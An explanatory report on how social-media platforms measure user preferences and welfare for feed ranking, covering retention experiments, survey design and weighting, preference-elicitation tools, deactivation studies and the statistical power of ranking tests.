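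The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from long experiments with chronological feeds, such as Meta's three-month tests in 2020. In a 2018 Facebook test, people with such a feed spent only 3% less time on the platform after ten days, but their time was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Across such experiments, Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking increases daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10% in the long run.

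These results are hard to dismiss as a novelty effect, but they have two weaknesses as evidence that engagement ranking serves people. First, the published figures mostly measure time spent or posts seen, not return visits. Meta did not report the effect on daily users in either of its tests, so the claim about retention rests largely on what people from the platforms say about unpublished experiments. Second, the normal feeds also relied on quality scores, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from predicting clicks.

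It is also unclear how a platform should use retention to rank individual posts. A user may see hundreds of posts before a return visit, and nobody can observe which of them caused it. Workshop participants said that estimating which value-model weights would maximise retention requires many large, long experiments. If a company uses ordinary logs instead, it may credit a kind of post with causing return visits when loyal users, who would have returned anyway, just see more of it.

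### Separating impulse from value

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) propose a way to learn from the timing of return visits. Like the potato chip model, their approach divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. They assume that moreish content makes people want to come back soon but that this effect fades quickly, while content with real value to the user has a longer-lasting effect.

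In their model, each user has a basic rate of visits, and every visit temporarily raises it. The increase at time $t$ after a visit is

$$\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 t} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 t}$$

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of value. Each $\alpha$ is the average number of extra visits that the effect triggers directly, and each $\beta$ is the speed at which it fades. Agarwal and colleagues mostly use $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ in their simulations. If time is in days and both values of $\alpha$ are 0.25, the two effects trigger the same number of visits but at different times:

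| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day from impulse | Extra visits per day from value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The values of $\alpha$ depend on what the user saw. If she tends to reopen the app within an hour of watching fight clips, but to return over several days after watching guitar lessons, the method will infer that fights appeal to her impulses and that lessons have value to her. The platform can then rank items by their estimated value alone.

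Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the effects of impulse and value if the two fade at different speeds and some other conditions hold. One of these is that the content of a visit does not depend on the timing of earlier visits, a condition that a recommender that updates after every visit could easily violate. In their simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest utility possible. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and value, their proxy for engagement, gave about half as much when the two conflicted even slightly.

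However, the simulated users followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the method needed a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. A platform could combine the records of similar users, as the researchers suggest, but it would have to identify similar users before knowing what they value.

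A larger difficulty is that the mathematics only separates fast effects from slow ones, and the link between slow effects and value is assumed. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. If a gambling app had a slow, lasting effect on how often someone visited, the method would record the app as highly valuable to her.

### Habit and lack of alternatives

People also return to things that do not benefit them. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research that found users may come back out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. A student whose classmates make all their plans on one app will open it every day, even if its feed gets worse.

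A randomised experiment deals with part of this objection. On average, two random groups of users have equally many friends on the platform and equally good alternatives, so neither factor can explain why one group returns more often. But a lack of alternatives can make a harmful change look minor. Suppose 80% of users need an app for school or work and will return whatever happens. If a redesign makes the app worse for everyone and a quarter of the other users leave, retention falls by only five percentage points. Researchers can learn more about what keeps people on a platform by paying them to leave.

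Random assignment does not remove the problem of habit, because one of the feeds may create the habit. Some users might come back because a feed is useful, and others because it has made them used to opening the app whenever they wait for a bus, but either will raise the number of daily users. A longer experiment helps to expose clickbait, since people gradually learn to avoid it, but it also gives a habit more time to form.

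## How can preferences be measured?

A platform that cannot tell habit from preference in its logs can ask its users, often with a survey about individual items. Users can also volunteer what they want by pressing a button such as "not interested" or, in some recent prototypes, by typing a request in ordinary words.

### Choosing the question

A survey designer first has to decide which judgement to measure, because questions that sound alike can get opposite answers. Suppose the user in the three-video example has just watched the street fight late at night.

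| Question | What she has to judge | What she might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | The video itself | Yes, it was exciting |
| Does it match your interests? | How well it fits her tastes | Yes, she often watches fights |
| Was it worth your time? | The video against other uses of the time | No, she should have been asleep |
| Will you come back for more like it? | Her own future behaviour | Yes, probably tomorrow night |
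| Do you want to see more like it? | The feed she would like to have | No |

A preference is a comparison, and only the "worth your time" and "want to see more" questions ask users to make one. A user's satisfaction, tastes and habits are evidence of what she prefers, but they can suggest the opposite of her actual preference.

Li and colleagues asked Kuaishou's viewers about their satisfaction, a choice they justify with the idea of experienced utility. The question appears while the video is still playing, so answers depend less on memory than they would afterwards. Viewers can also answer "uncertain", so those without an opinion don't have to invent one.

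Small changes in wording also matter. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found large differences between answers to whether a post makes "you" angry and whether it would make "people" angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second because people may be reluctant to admit things about themselves. Participants also said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A video can easily be "worth your time", and if people say this of nearly every video, their answers will not help to rank them. YouTube has dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, the highest of which is "absolutely outstanding".

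A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Some platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing quality scores, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" partly for this reason. Answers to such a question may still help find bad posts, but they are weak evidence that users share the company's view of quality, because the company chose the question to match that view.

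Before launching a survey question, researchers can ask a few people to think aloud as they answer it. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta with eight Americans, in sessions of about half an hour. They asked participants what the question meant, what content had come to mind, how they had reached their answer and whether the response options suited it. Seven of the eight could reliably distinguish the new question from two older ones. A test this small can expose confusing wording, but it can't show how people will understand the question in the 18 countries where Meta later used it.

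### Who sees the question and who answers

The platform next decides at random which views to follow with a question. A random sample of views describes the average view, so heavy users influence the results most. To learn about the average user, a platform has to sample users instead, or give light users' answers more weight.

Even a random sample can exclude some video views by design. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This excludes people who have seen too little to judge, but also most of the videos that viewers rejected at once. Bakhshi and colleagues allowed their question to appear after any video, including one the user had skipped. A model trained only on samples like Kuaishou's has to extrapolate to the videos people like least.

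Most people ignore survey questions, and those who answer may not be representative. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users, half of whom are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users answer but only 1% of the others do. The platform receives 100 positive answers and 50 negative ones, and concludes that 67% of its users are satisfied.

The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom answer. If $y_i$ is 1 for a positive answer and 0 for any other, and $r_i$ is the estimated chance that this person would respond, then

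$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / r_i}{\sum_i 1 / r_i}$$

If the platform knew the true response rates, it would count each positive answer 50 times and each negative answer 100 times, which gives 5,000 of each and the correct figure of 50%. But it does not know which of the people who did not respond are satisfied, so it has to estimate $r_i$ from what it can observe.

Weighting survey answers by frequency of use sometimes corrects for uneven response rates. Suppose 5,000 daily users answer 2% of the time and 80% of them are satisfied, while 5,000 occasional users answer 1% of the time and 20% of them are satisfied. The raw answers are 60% positive, and weighting brings the figure down to the correct 50%. Weighting doesn't help if half of each group is satisfied and satisfied people answer twice as often as the others within both groups. If the response rate is 1.5% in each group,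 the platform gives every answer the same weight and reports that 67% of users are satisfied, when the correct figure is 50%.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for differences in who answers its surveys. TikTok trains a second model to predict who will submit an answer, and one of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. The model should therefore be good at correcting for people who answer every survey. It will be less useful for someone who answers only when a video annoys her, unless other information about her or the video helps predict this.

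### Predicting everyone else's answers

The platform now trains a model on the answers it has, which involves choices that users never see. Bakhshi and colleagues, for example, counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two opposite answers as no. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at distinguishing yes from no. The model was therefore trained without any examples of indifference, although people may be indifferent to much of their feed.

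One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful. Suppose a system picks the video with the best predicted answer out of ten, and that predictions and answers both follow bell curves. On average, the chosen video will score about 0.3 standard deviations above a typical one, compared with 1.5 if the predictions were perfect. That fifth of the possible improvement may be well worth having over billions of views, even though the model will often be wrong about what one person thinks of one video.

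Unstable answers also limit the correlation. If people's answers about the same video on two different days correlate at only 0.5, even a model that predicted their settled opinions perfectly would correlate with either day's answers at no more than $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A platform could find out how much of the error comes from unstable answers by asking some people the same question twice. Several platforms also found that a single model performed differently across topics such as cats and politics, so they may need to collect extra answers on topics where it does badly.

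Finally, the platform tests the model on survey answers left out of the training data, and then in a live test. In a seven-day test at Kuaishou, the survey-trained system raised the rate of "satisfied" answers by 0.9% in one part of the app and 0.5% in another, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Yu and colleagues report that "inappropriate" survey answers at TikTok fell by 2.1% after their model launched, and that users' reports and dislikes fell by similar amounts.

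Researchers also compare survey answers with behaviour, but they disagree about how closely the two should match. Li and colleagues treat their survey as valid partly because people who said they were dissatisfied had also engaged less than usual with the video. Bakhshi and colleagues emphasise that their survey answers overlap little with clicks, likes and watch time, and so add information. A survey would be redundant if its answers matched behaviour perfectly, but answers unrelated to behaviour could be either new information or noise.

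### Meta's interest survey

The User True Interest Survey, which Meta described in January 2026, follows this whole procedure. Each day Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions on Facebook Reels and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias and converts them to yes or no before training its model.

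Besides raising precision (the share of picks that viewers confirmed) from the 48.3% of Meta's old rules of thumb to 63.2%, the new model raised recall, the share of all true matches found, from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together these figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the rated videos a match. For every 1,000 rated videos, the results were roughly as follows:

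| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked out as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correct picks | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

A rule that never predicted a match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The old rules were therefore a poor guide to what viewers said about their interests. The new model is a real improvement, but it still gets more than a quarter of videos wrong.

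Meta then used the predictions to rank likely matches higher and unlikely ones lower in a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The change in ratings is the better evidence that people saw more of what interests them, since engagement could have risen for other reasons. Meta acknowledges that it still needs to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers the survey.

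A video can match someone's interests without benefiting her. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. She might well rate them a close match to her interests. Interest can also differ from preference. Someone who follows politics closely may recognise that a political video matches her interests but prefer not to watch it that evening.

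### Asking whether people will return

To find a question that would predict retention, Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared the answers with responses to Meta's interest question and to "Was this video worth your time?" From December 2024 to January 2025, they collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question.

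They then tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. A model given each person's past use, activity that day and other details was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. Among people with little recorded history, adding the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

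In a 14-day live test, ranking partly by predicted answers raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and the prevalence of reported content by 1.4%. These falls are better evidence that the new ranking suited people than the extra sessions are, because users who reject fewer videos have probably seen fewer that they didn't want.

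When people are asked how likely they are to return, they are forecasting their own behaviour, so it is unsurprising that their answers predict behaviour better than answers to questions about interests or time. This question may also be the least useful of the three for finding out what they prefer. Someone who watches fights every night against her better judgement can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return for more. She might also say that the fight wasn't worth her time and then come back the next day. Her second answer fails as a prediction of next-day return, but it reveals a conflict that the log does not show.

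Bakhshi and colleagues say their results cover only short-term return and do not establish longer-term value to users. A company could use the survey answers as an early sign of retention without claiming anything about preferences. But citing the survey as independent evidence that retention reflects what users want would be circular, because the company judged the survey by how well it predicted retention.

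### What people actually and ideally want

Even a direct question about what people want can be ambiguous. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) separated two meanings by asking 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They trained models on the answers to predict both kinds of preference.

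In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read 42 of the articles now or save them for later. The software then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each participant. People in the first group received the article that one model predicted would best fit their actual preferences, people in the second received the article that another model predicted would best fit their ideal preferences, and people in the third received a random article. The researchers compared the reactions of the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models favoured different articles.

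| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The first system would have done better on a test of clicks or enjoyment, but the second did better on whether people felt better off and would use the service again. The second tended to recommend personal finance tips where the first recommended a story about a paternity scandal.

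The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a preference question can change what a recommender trained on the answers will show, and how people judge it. The size of the effect on a real feed is less clear. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because those articles produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. Each person saw only one recommendation and had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The results were similar for those who had chosen it, but on a real feed the 60% of the ideal group who had not might never have read it and benefited.

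People may also have given answers that made them look good. In the training data, personalised predictions of actual preferences beat giving everyone the most popular article by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. For ideal preferences, the advantage was only 3.2 points, which suggests that people's ideal preferences differed less than their actual ones. People may agree on what is worth reading, or they may be giving the answers they think are expected of them. The same doubt applies to the ratings of feeling "better off", since a participant who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also think she ought to say she gained from it.

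### Buttons and settings

User controls let people state a preference at the moment they care about it, but few people use them. Some platforms have tried introducing the controls at sign-up, prompting people to use them, or putting them on every post, and one of these platforms raised participation as much as tenfold.

Negative feedback can give a platform information that likes do not, and a model trained on such feedback from even a few people can improve everyone's feed. In 2022, Facebook used presses of the small "X" on posts to train a model that predicts what people will dislike. Ranking with this model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of what the company called "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

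People sometimes press a feedback button for reasons unrelated to what they want in their own feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who reported posts to help their own account or cause, and some platforms limit how much such signals count. Even sincere feedback can be hard to interpret. Someone who marks a guitar lesson "not interested" may dislike the teacher, already know the song or have given up the guitar.

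Controls may also do too little to be worth using. A user who presses a button several times and sees no change has a good reason to stop. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found existing controls often ineffective.

### Requests in ordinary language

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, allow people to be more specific. A user of CTRL-Rec can type a request such as "movies with inclement weather", and the system adds a term to the usual score:

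$$\text{new score} = \text{usual score} + w \times \text{predicted fit with the request}$$

where $w$ sets how much the request counts. To train the system, Carroll and colleagues had language models write requests that film viewers might make and judge how well various films met them. They then trained a faster model on 220,000 of these judgements, so that the system can respond to a new request immediately without a language model having to assess every film.

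They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters plus typed requests, in varying order. On seven-point scales, typed requests raised the average rating for ease of expressing preferences from 3.2 to 6.2, for control from 4.4 to 5.4 and for satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of films that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with typed requests and 14% without, but the study had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

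The participants were film enthusiasts who had set aside half an hour to choose a film. Someone scrolling through short videos at a bus stop has less reason to write a sentence, and may not know what to write. One participant also deliberately kept her description vague, because she didn't want to receive exactly what she asked for.

Typed descriptions are useful for prediction too. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found that written profiles of people's tastes predicted new users' preferences much better than a standard method based on past interactions. Combining text and interactions worked best.

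### Preferences that form in the asking

Surveys and controls are most useful if people already have preferences to report. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that people often work out what they want from a feed only by reflecting on it, and then change their minds. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts therefore asks for preferences while people scroll. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass may suggest avoiding such videos. If she has asked for science facts and a video about human culture appears, it may ask whether the video counts.

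Compass then removes unwanted videos from the feed and inserts wanted ones. It also searches for, watches and likes suitable videos in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of them. An analyst relying on YouTube's log would mistake these actions for the user's own choices, although in this case the log may be closer to her preferences than a record of only her own choices would be.

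The researchers gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Users of the simpler version had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed, and one of them forgot that the software existed. They revised their preferences an average of 0.14 times each, compared with 11.5 times for Compass users. Videos that matched what people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% with the simpler version.

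Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds, but their higher ratings for time well spent could easily have been due to chance in such a small study. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because Compass did far more to change the feed automatically too. And a feed that matches what someone wrote down may not be one she would endorse a month later.

A tool that helps people form preferences will influence which ones they form. Compass users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where the software made suggestions. A person who accepts "avoid video games" may have recognised something she already thought, or may have agreed because the suggestion sounded sensible and accepting it took one tap. Barua and colleagues also noticed that people mostly wrote about the topics on their screens and seldom about compulsive use or the variety of their feeds.

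Asking more often also introduces errors, because tired people answer carelessly. Bakhshi and colleagues varied the order of the options so that people who always pick the first one would not all favor the same option. Compass lets users reduce the number of prompts. A platform could also show some users a suggestion and ask others an open question, then ask both groups the same question a few weeks later. If people who accepted "avoid video games" have since dropped that preference much more often than people who thought of it themselves, many of them were probably just agreeing with the software.

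## How can effects on welfare be measured?

Even if a platform knew exactly what its users preferred, it would still have to find out whether its feed was good for them. To do that, it would need a measure of how well their lives are going and a way to tell how much of any change the feed caused.

Stray and colleagues describe "well-being" as an umbrella term for a wide variety of measures. Each measure relies on some idea of what welfare is.

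| Measure | Typical question | Idea of welfare behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How do you feel right now? | Pleasant experience |
| Recalled mood | How often did you feel happy in the past four weeks? | Pleasant experience, as the person remembers it |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life? | A life that meets the person's own standards |
| Specific harms and capacities | Has anyone bullied you here in the past week? | Having certain goods and avoiding certain evils |
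| Money | How much would we have to pay you to leave for four weeks? | Getting what one prefers |

Different measures of welfare can move in opposite directions. Someone who gives up her evening videos to look after a sick parent may feel worse from hour to hour but be more satisfied with her life. Averaging welfare effects in dollars also gives more weight to users who have more to spend, because \$50 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

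### Why compare random groups?

A single item's effect on welfare cannot be observed directly, as a click or a survey answer can. Suppose a user watches a guitar lesson and reports a good mood an hour later. She may be happy because it is Friday, and nobody can observe how she would have felt if the system had shown her the street fight instead. Her satisfaction with the past month is even harder to attribute to particular items, because it reflects her job, health and family as well as thousands of posts.

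Even when a study follows people over time, something else may explain a link between their use of a platform and their welfare. *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults* (Ybarra, 2013) describes a study in which participants received text messages five times a day for two weeks. The more they used Facebook between two messages, the worse they felt at the second, and heavier users also became less satisfied with their lives. Facebook may have caused these declines, but someone whose friends cancel on her may also use Facebook more that evening and feel worse afterwards because they cancelled.

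Random assignment solves this problem because the two groups will contain about the same number of people with cancelled plans. If average welfare then differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what the researchers changed.

Estimates of welfare effects depend heavily on the method used. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them an optional one-week break from social media. According to Medical News Today, the 373 participants reported 24.8% fewer symptoms of depression and 16% fewer of anxiety. The study had no randomised comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of this came from the break and how much from expecting it to help. Randomised experiments have generally found much smaller effects.

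### Paying people to leave

The most direct experiments pay a random group to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who deactivated their accounts spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

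Two of the same economists later worked with researchers at Meta and elsewhere on a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). They offered a random 27% of participants \$150 to stay away from one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The others received \$25 to stay away for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of staying away for five more weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

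| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in mood index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Reduction in time on the platform's app (minutes a day) | 37 | 20 |
| Reduction in time on all apps (minutes a day) | 9 | About 0 |

These improvements are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the mood index to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with those of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, which improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

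The result for Instagram is also less certain, because it is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes the researchers tested. The largest improvement from leaving Instagram was among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so these results need confirmation.

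People who left Facebook used other apps for about three-quarters of the time they saved, and people who left Instagram used them for all of it. The experiment therefore mostly compared these platforms with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other phone use.

On a typical day, 15–20% of the people paid to stay off the platform used it anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers kept everyone in their original group, because dropping the people who came back would have biased the comparison. Those who managed to stay away may have had more willpower or less need of the platform. The researchers then scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of staying away completely. For example, if being offered the money improves mood by 0.052 and reduces use by 87%, staying away completely improves mood by about 0.052 / 0.87 = 0.060.

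Seven earlier experiments with at least a week of abstention had found a larger average effect of 0.11, but most had few participants. One with 151 people found an improvement of 0.02, and another with 140 people found 0.47. Reviews have also reached different results. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) mentions one that pooled 32 experiments and found small benefits from restricting social media, and another that found no effects.

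Asking people to cut down is a weaker test of social media's effects than paying them to leave. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University, with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, participants averaged nearly three hours a day on social media, and the researchers asked some of them to limit their top three apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Their mental health did not improve, but most of them broke the limit, and on average they cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about what would happen to someone who actually went from three hours to 30 minutes, though they are good evidence that telling people to cut down does little for them.

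### Why demand money to feel better?

People can want a substantial payment to leave a platform even though leaving slightly improves the average user's mood. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that American college students required an average of \$59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and \$47 to give up Instagram. By the standard economic measure, about nine in ten students gained from using these platforms.

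One explanation is that people want more than a good mood. The Facebook users who left in 2018 knew less about the news afterward, and someone might reasonably accept a little more anxiety to stay informed or to hear about a friend's new baby. On this view, the payment measures benefits that the mood questions miss.

Another explanation is that people misjudge what leaving would be like. After four weeks without Facebook, participants in the 2018 experiment put a lower value on it than the control group did. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard measure may overstate the benefits. The lower value could also mean that people had lost a habit, or had found other ways to keep in touch that they would not otherwise have looked for.

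The two measures may also describe different people. The 2020 study included only users willing to leave for \$25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed it. A shopkeeper who finds most of her customers through Instagram would probably have refused, so the results would not reflect that leaving might worsen her mood.

Finally, the payment is for quitting a platform that other people keep using. A student who gives up Instagram while all her friends stay on it may miss invitations and jokes, and she will want compensation for that even if she would be happier had the platform never existed.

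### When everyone else stays

Suppose a student's welfare would be 0 if nobody at her university used an app. If everyone uses it, including her, her welfare is −10, because she spends too long on it and compares herself with others. If everyone except her uses it, her welfare is −60, because she is left out. Measuring these in dollars gives two very different valuations:

$$\text{value of using it, given that others do} = -10 - (-60) = 50$$

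$$\text{value of the app's existence} = -10 - 0 = -10$$

She would need at least \$50 to leave the app on her own, but she would pay up to \$10 for everyone to leave. She can be in this position without lacking self-control, because using the app is her best response to what the others do.

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both values in experiments with more than 1,000 students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave for four weeks while others stayed. They then asked the same question assuming that all participating students at the university would be paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether students would want everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, and how much they would pay for this or need to be paid to accept it. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers told students that they would carry out the group deactivation if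 they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | \$59 | \$47 |
| Average payment needed to leave when other participants do too | \$40 | \$36 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | \$28 | \$10 |
| Users for whom the platform's existence has negative value | 64% | 48% |

Students without an account would pay even more for everyone to leave (\$67 for TikTok and \$39 for Instagram). When asked why they stayed on a platform they would rather do without, users most often cited fear of missing out.

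Adding up individual valuations is misleading. Suppose 1,000 Instagram users would each need \$47 to leave while the others stay, but would together pay \$10,000 to get rid of the platform. Adding up their individual valuations gives \$47,000 of benefits. This total counts protection from being left out as a benefit, although nobody would need that protection if the platform did not exist.

Students might have said they wanted everyone to leave because they dislike technology companies or the sight of people staring at phones. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people can do without even when their friends use them. Students still placed a large positive value on maps, so the negative values for TikTok and Instagram probably do not come from how the questions were asked. Participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the group deactivation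 of Instagram would go ahead, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform.

The version published in the *American Economic Review*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Its evidence is still about the preferences of college students, who may be more afraid of missing out than older users. It also does not show how students would feel if everyone left social media, because they have never experienced a university without it and could be wrong about what that would be like.

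The deactivation experiments cannot fill this gap, because they too measured the effect of leaving while most other people stayed. The closest evidence comes from 2004 and 2005, when Facebook spread from college to college and the students at each one gained access at about the same time. A study that Allcott and colleagues cite found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, somewhat more than the improvement from leaving individually in 2020. But Facebook had no news feed in the earlier period, so the two figures are for quite different products.

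### How many people does a ranking test need?

Platforms usually want to know whether one way of ranking posts is better for users than another, and they rarely test what happens when people leave. The difference between two rankings is likely to be small. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. It then surveyed 100,000 people and compared users who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company found no difference in general well-being.

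Large ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The number of people needed to detect an effect of that size follows from a standard formula. For two equal groups and an effect of $d$ standard deviations,

$$n \text{ per group} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

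| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | About 390 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.01 | About 157,000 |

Detecting an effect one-fifth as big requires a sample 25 times larger. Researchers can reduce the sample needed by asking people the same questions before the test begins and adjusting for their answers. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the sample.

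With two groups of 50,000, Facebook's survey would have had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 people were in the holdout group, the effect would have had to be about 0.03 for the same chance of detection. Either way, the survey should have detected an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook altogether (0.060), but it could easily have missed one of 0.01.

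Even an effect as small as 0.01 may matter on a large platform. On the happiness question in the 2020 study, it is equivalent to about 0.8% of people moving up one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". On a platform with a billion users, that is about eight million people.

Academic experiments are usually too small to find such effects. For example, the 2026 experiment with a less toxic feed, which Northwestern University describes, had only 2,000 participants, all American users of the social network Bluesky. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned them to the engagement-based, chronological or redesigned feed for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

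Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their own network as more hostile to political opponents. After the election, users of the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

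People can enjoy Bluesky without it improving their lives, just as a person can enjoy a casino that is ruining her. With about 670 people per feed, the simple formula implies that the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 standard deviations or more, although the weekly surveys would have made it somewhat more sensitive. It would probably have missed an effect on general well-being as large as that of quitting Facebook. Bluesky's users also lean left, and an election is an unusual time to study political posts.

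### What a null result leaves open

When a test finds no difference, the first thing to check is how large a difference it could have detected. Study 1 of the Carleton experiments divided 190 students among four groups of about 48. For groups of that size, the simple formula gives a smallest detectable effect of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, around ten times the effect of leaving Facebook. Repeated weekly surveys would make smaller effects detectable, but not nearly as small as the effect of leaving Facebook.

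Even a very large test can miss serious effects on a small share of users. Suppose a new ranking lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for the 5% of users who have an eating disorder, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, so a test on all users would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. If the platform could identify the vulnerable users beforehand and survey only them, about 390 in each group would be enough. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average, for example if a ranking makes lonely users happier and anxious users more anxious.

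Platforms need to choose which groups to compare before the results come in, because a researcher who compares 20 groups will find about one "significant" effect by chance even if the ranking has done nothing. Platforms disagree about how often comparing groups is worthwhile. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while others said that most changes affected nearly everyone in similar proportions.

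As with the Twitter audit, a test can also miss effects that work through what people post. If rewarding angry posts makes writers angrier and lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations in both groups, the test finds no difference between them. Many publishers say they respond to ranking changes in ways that ordinary tests fail to capture. A platform could detect more of these effects by changing the ranking for whole schools or cities and comparing them with others. However, people in the same city have much in common, so assigning 100 cities to different rankings provides far less information than assigning their residents individually.

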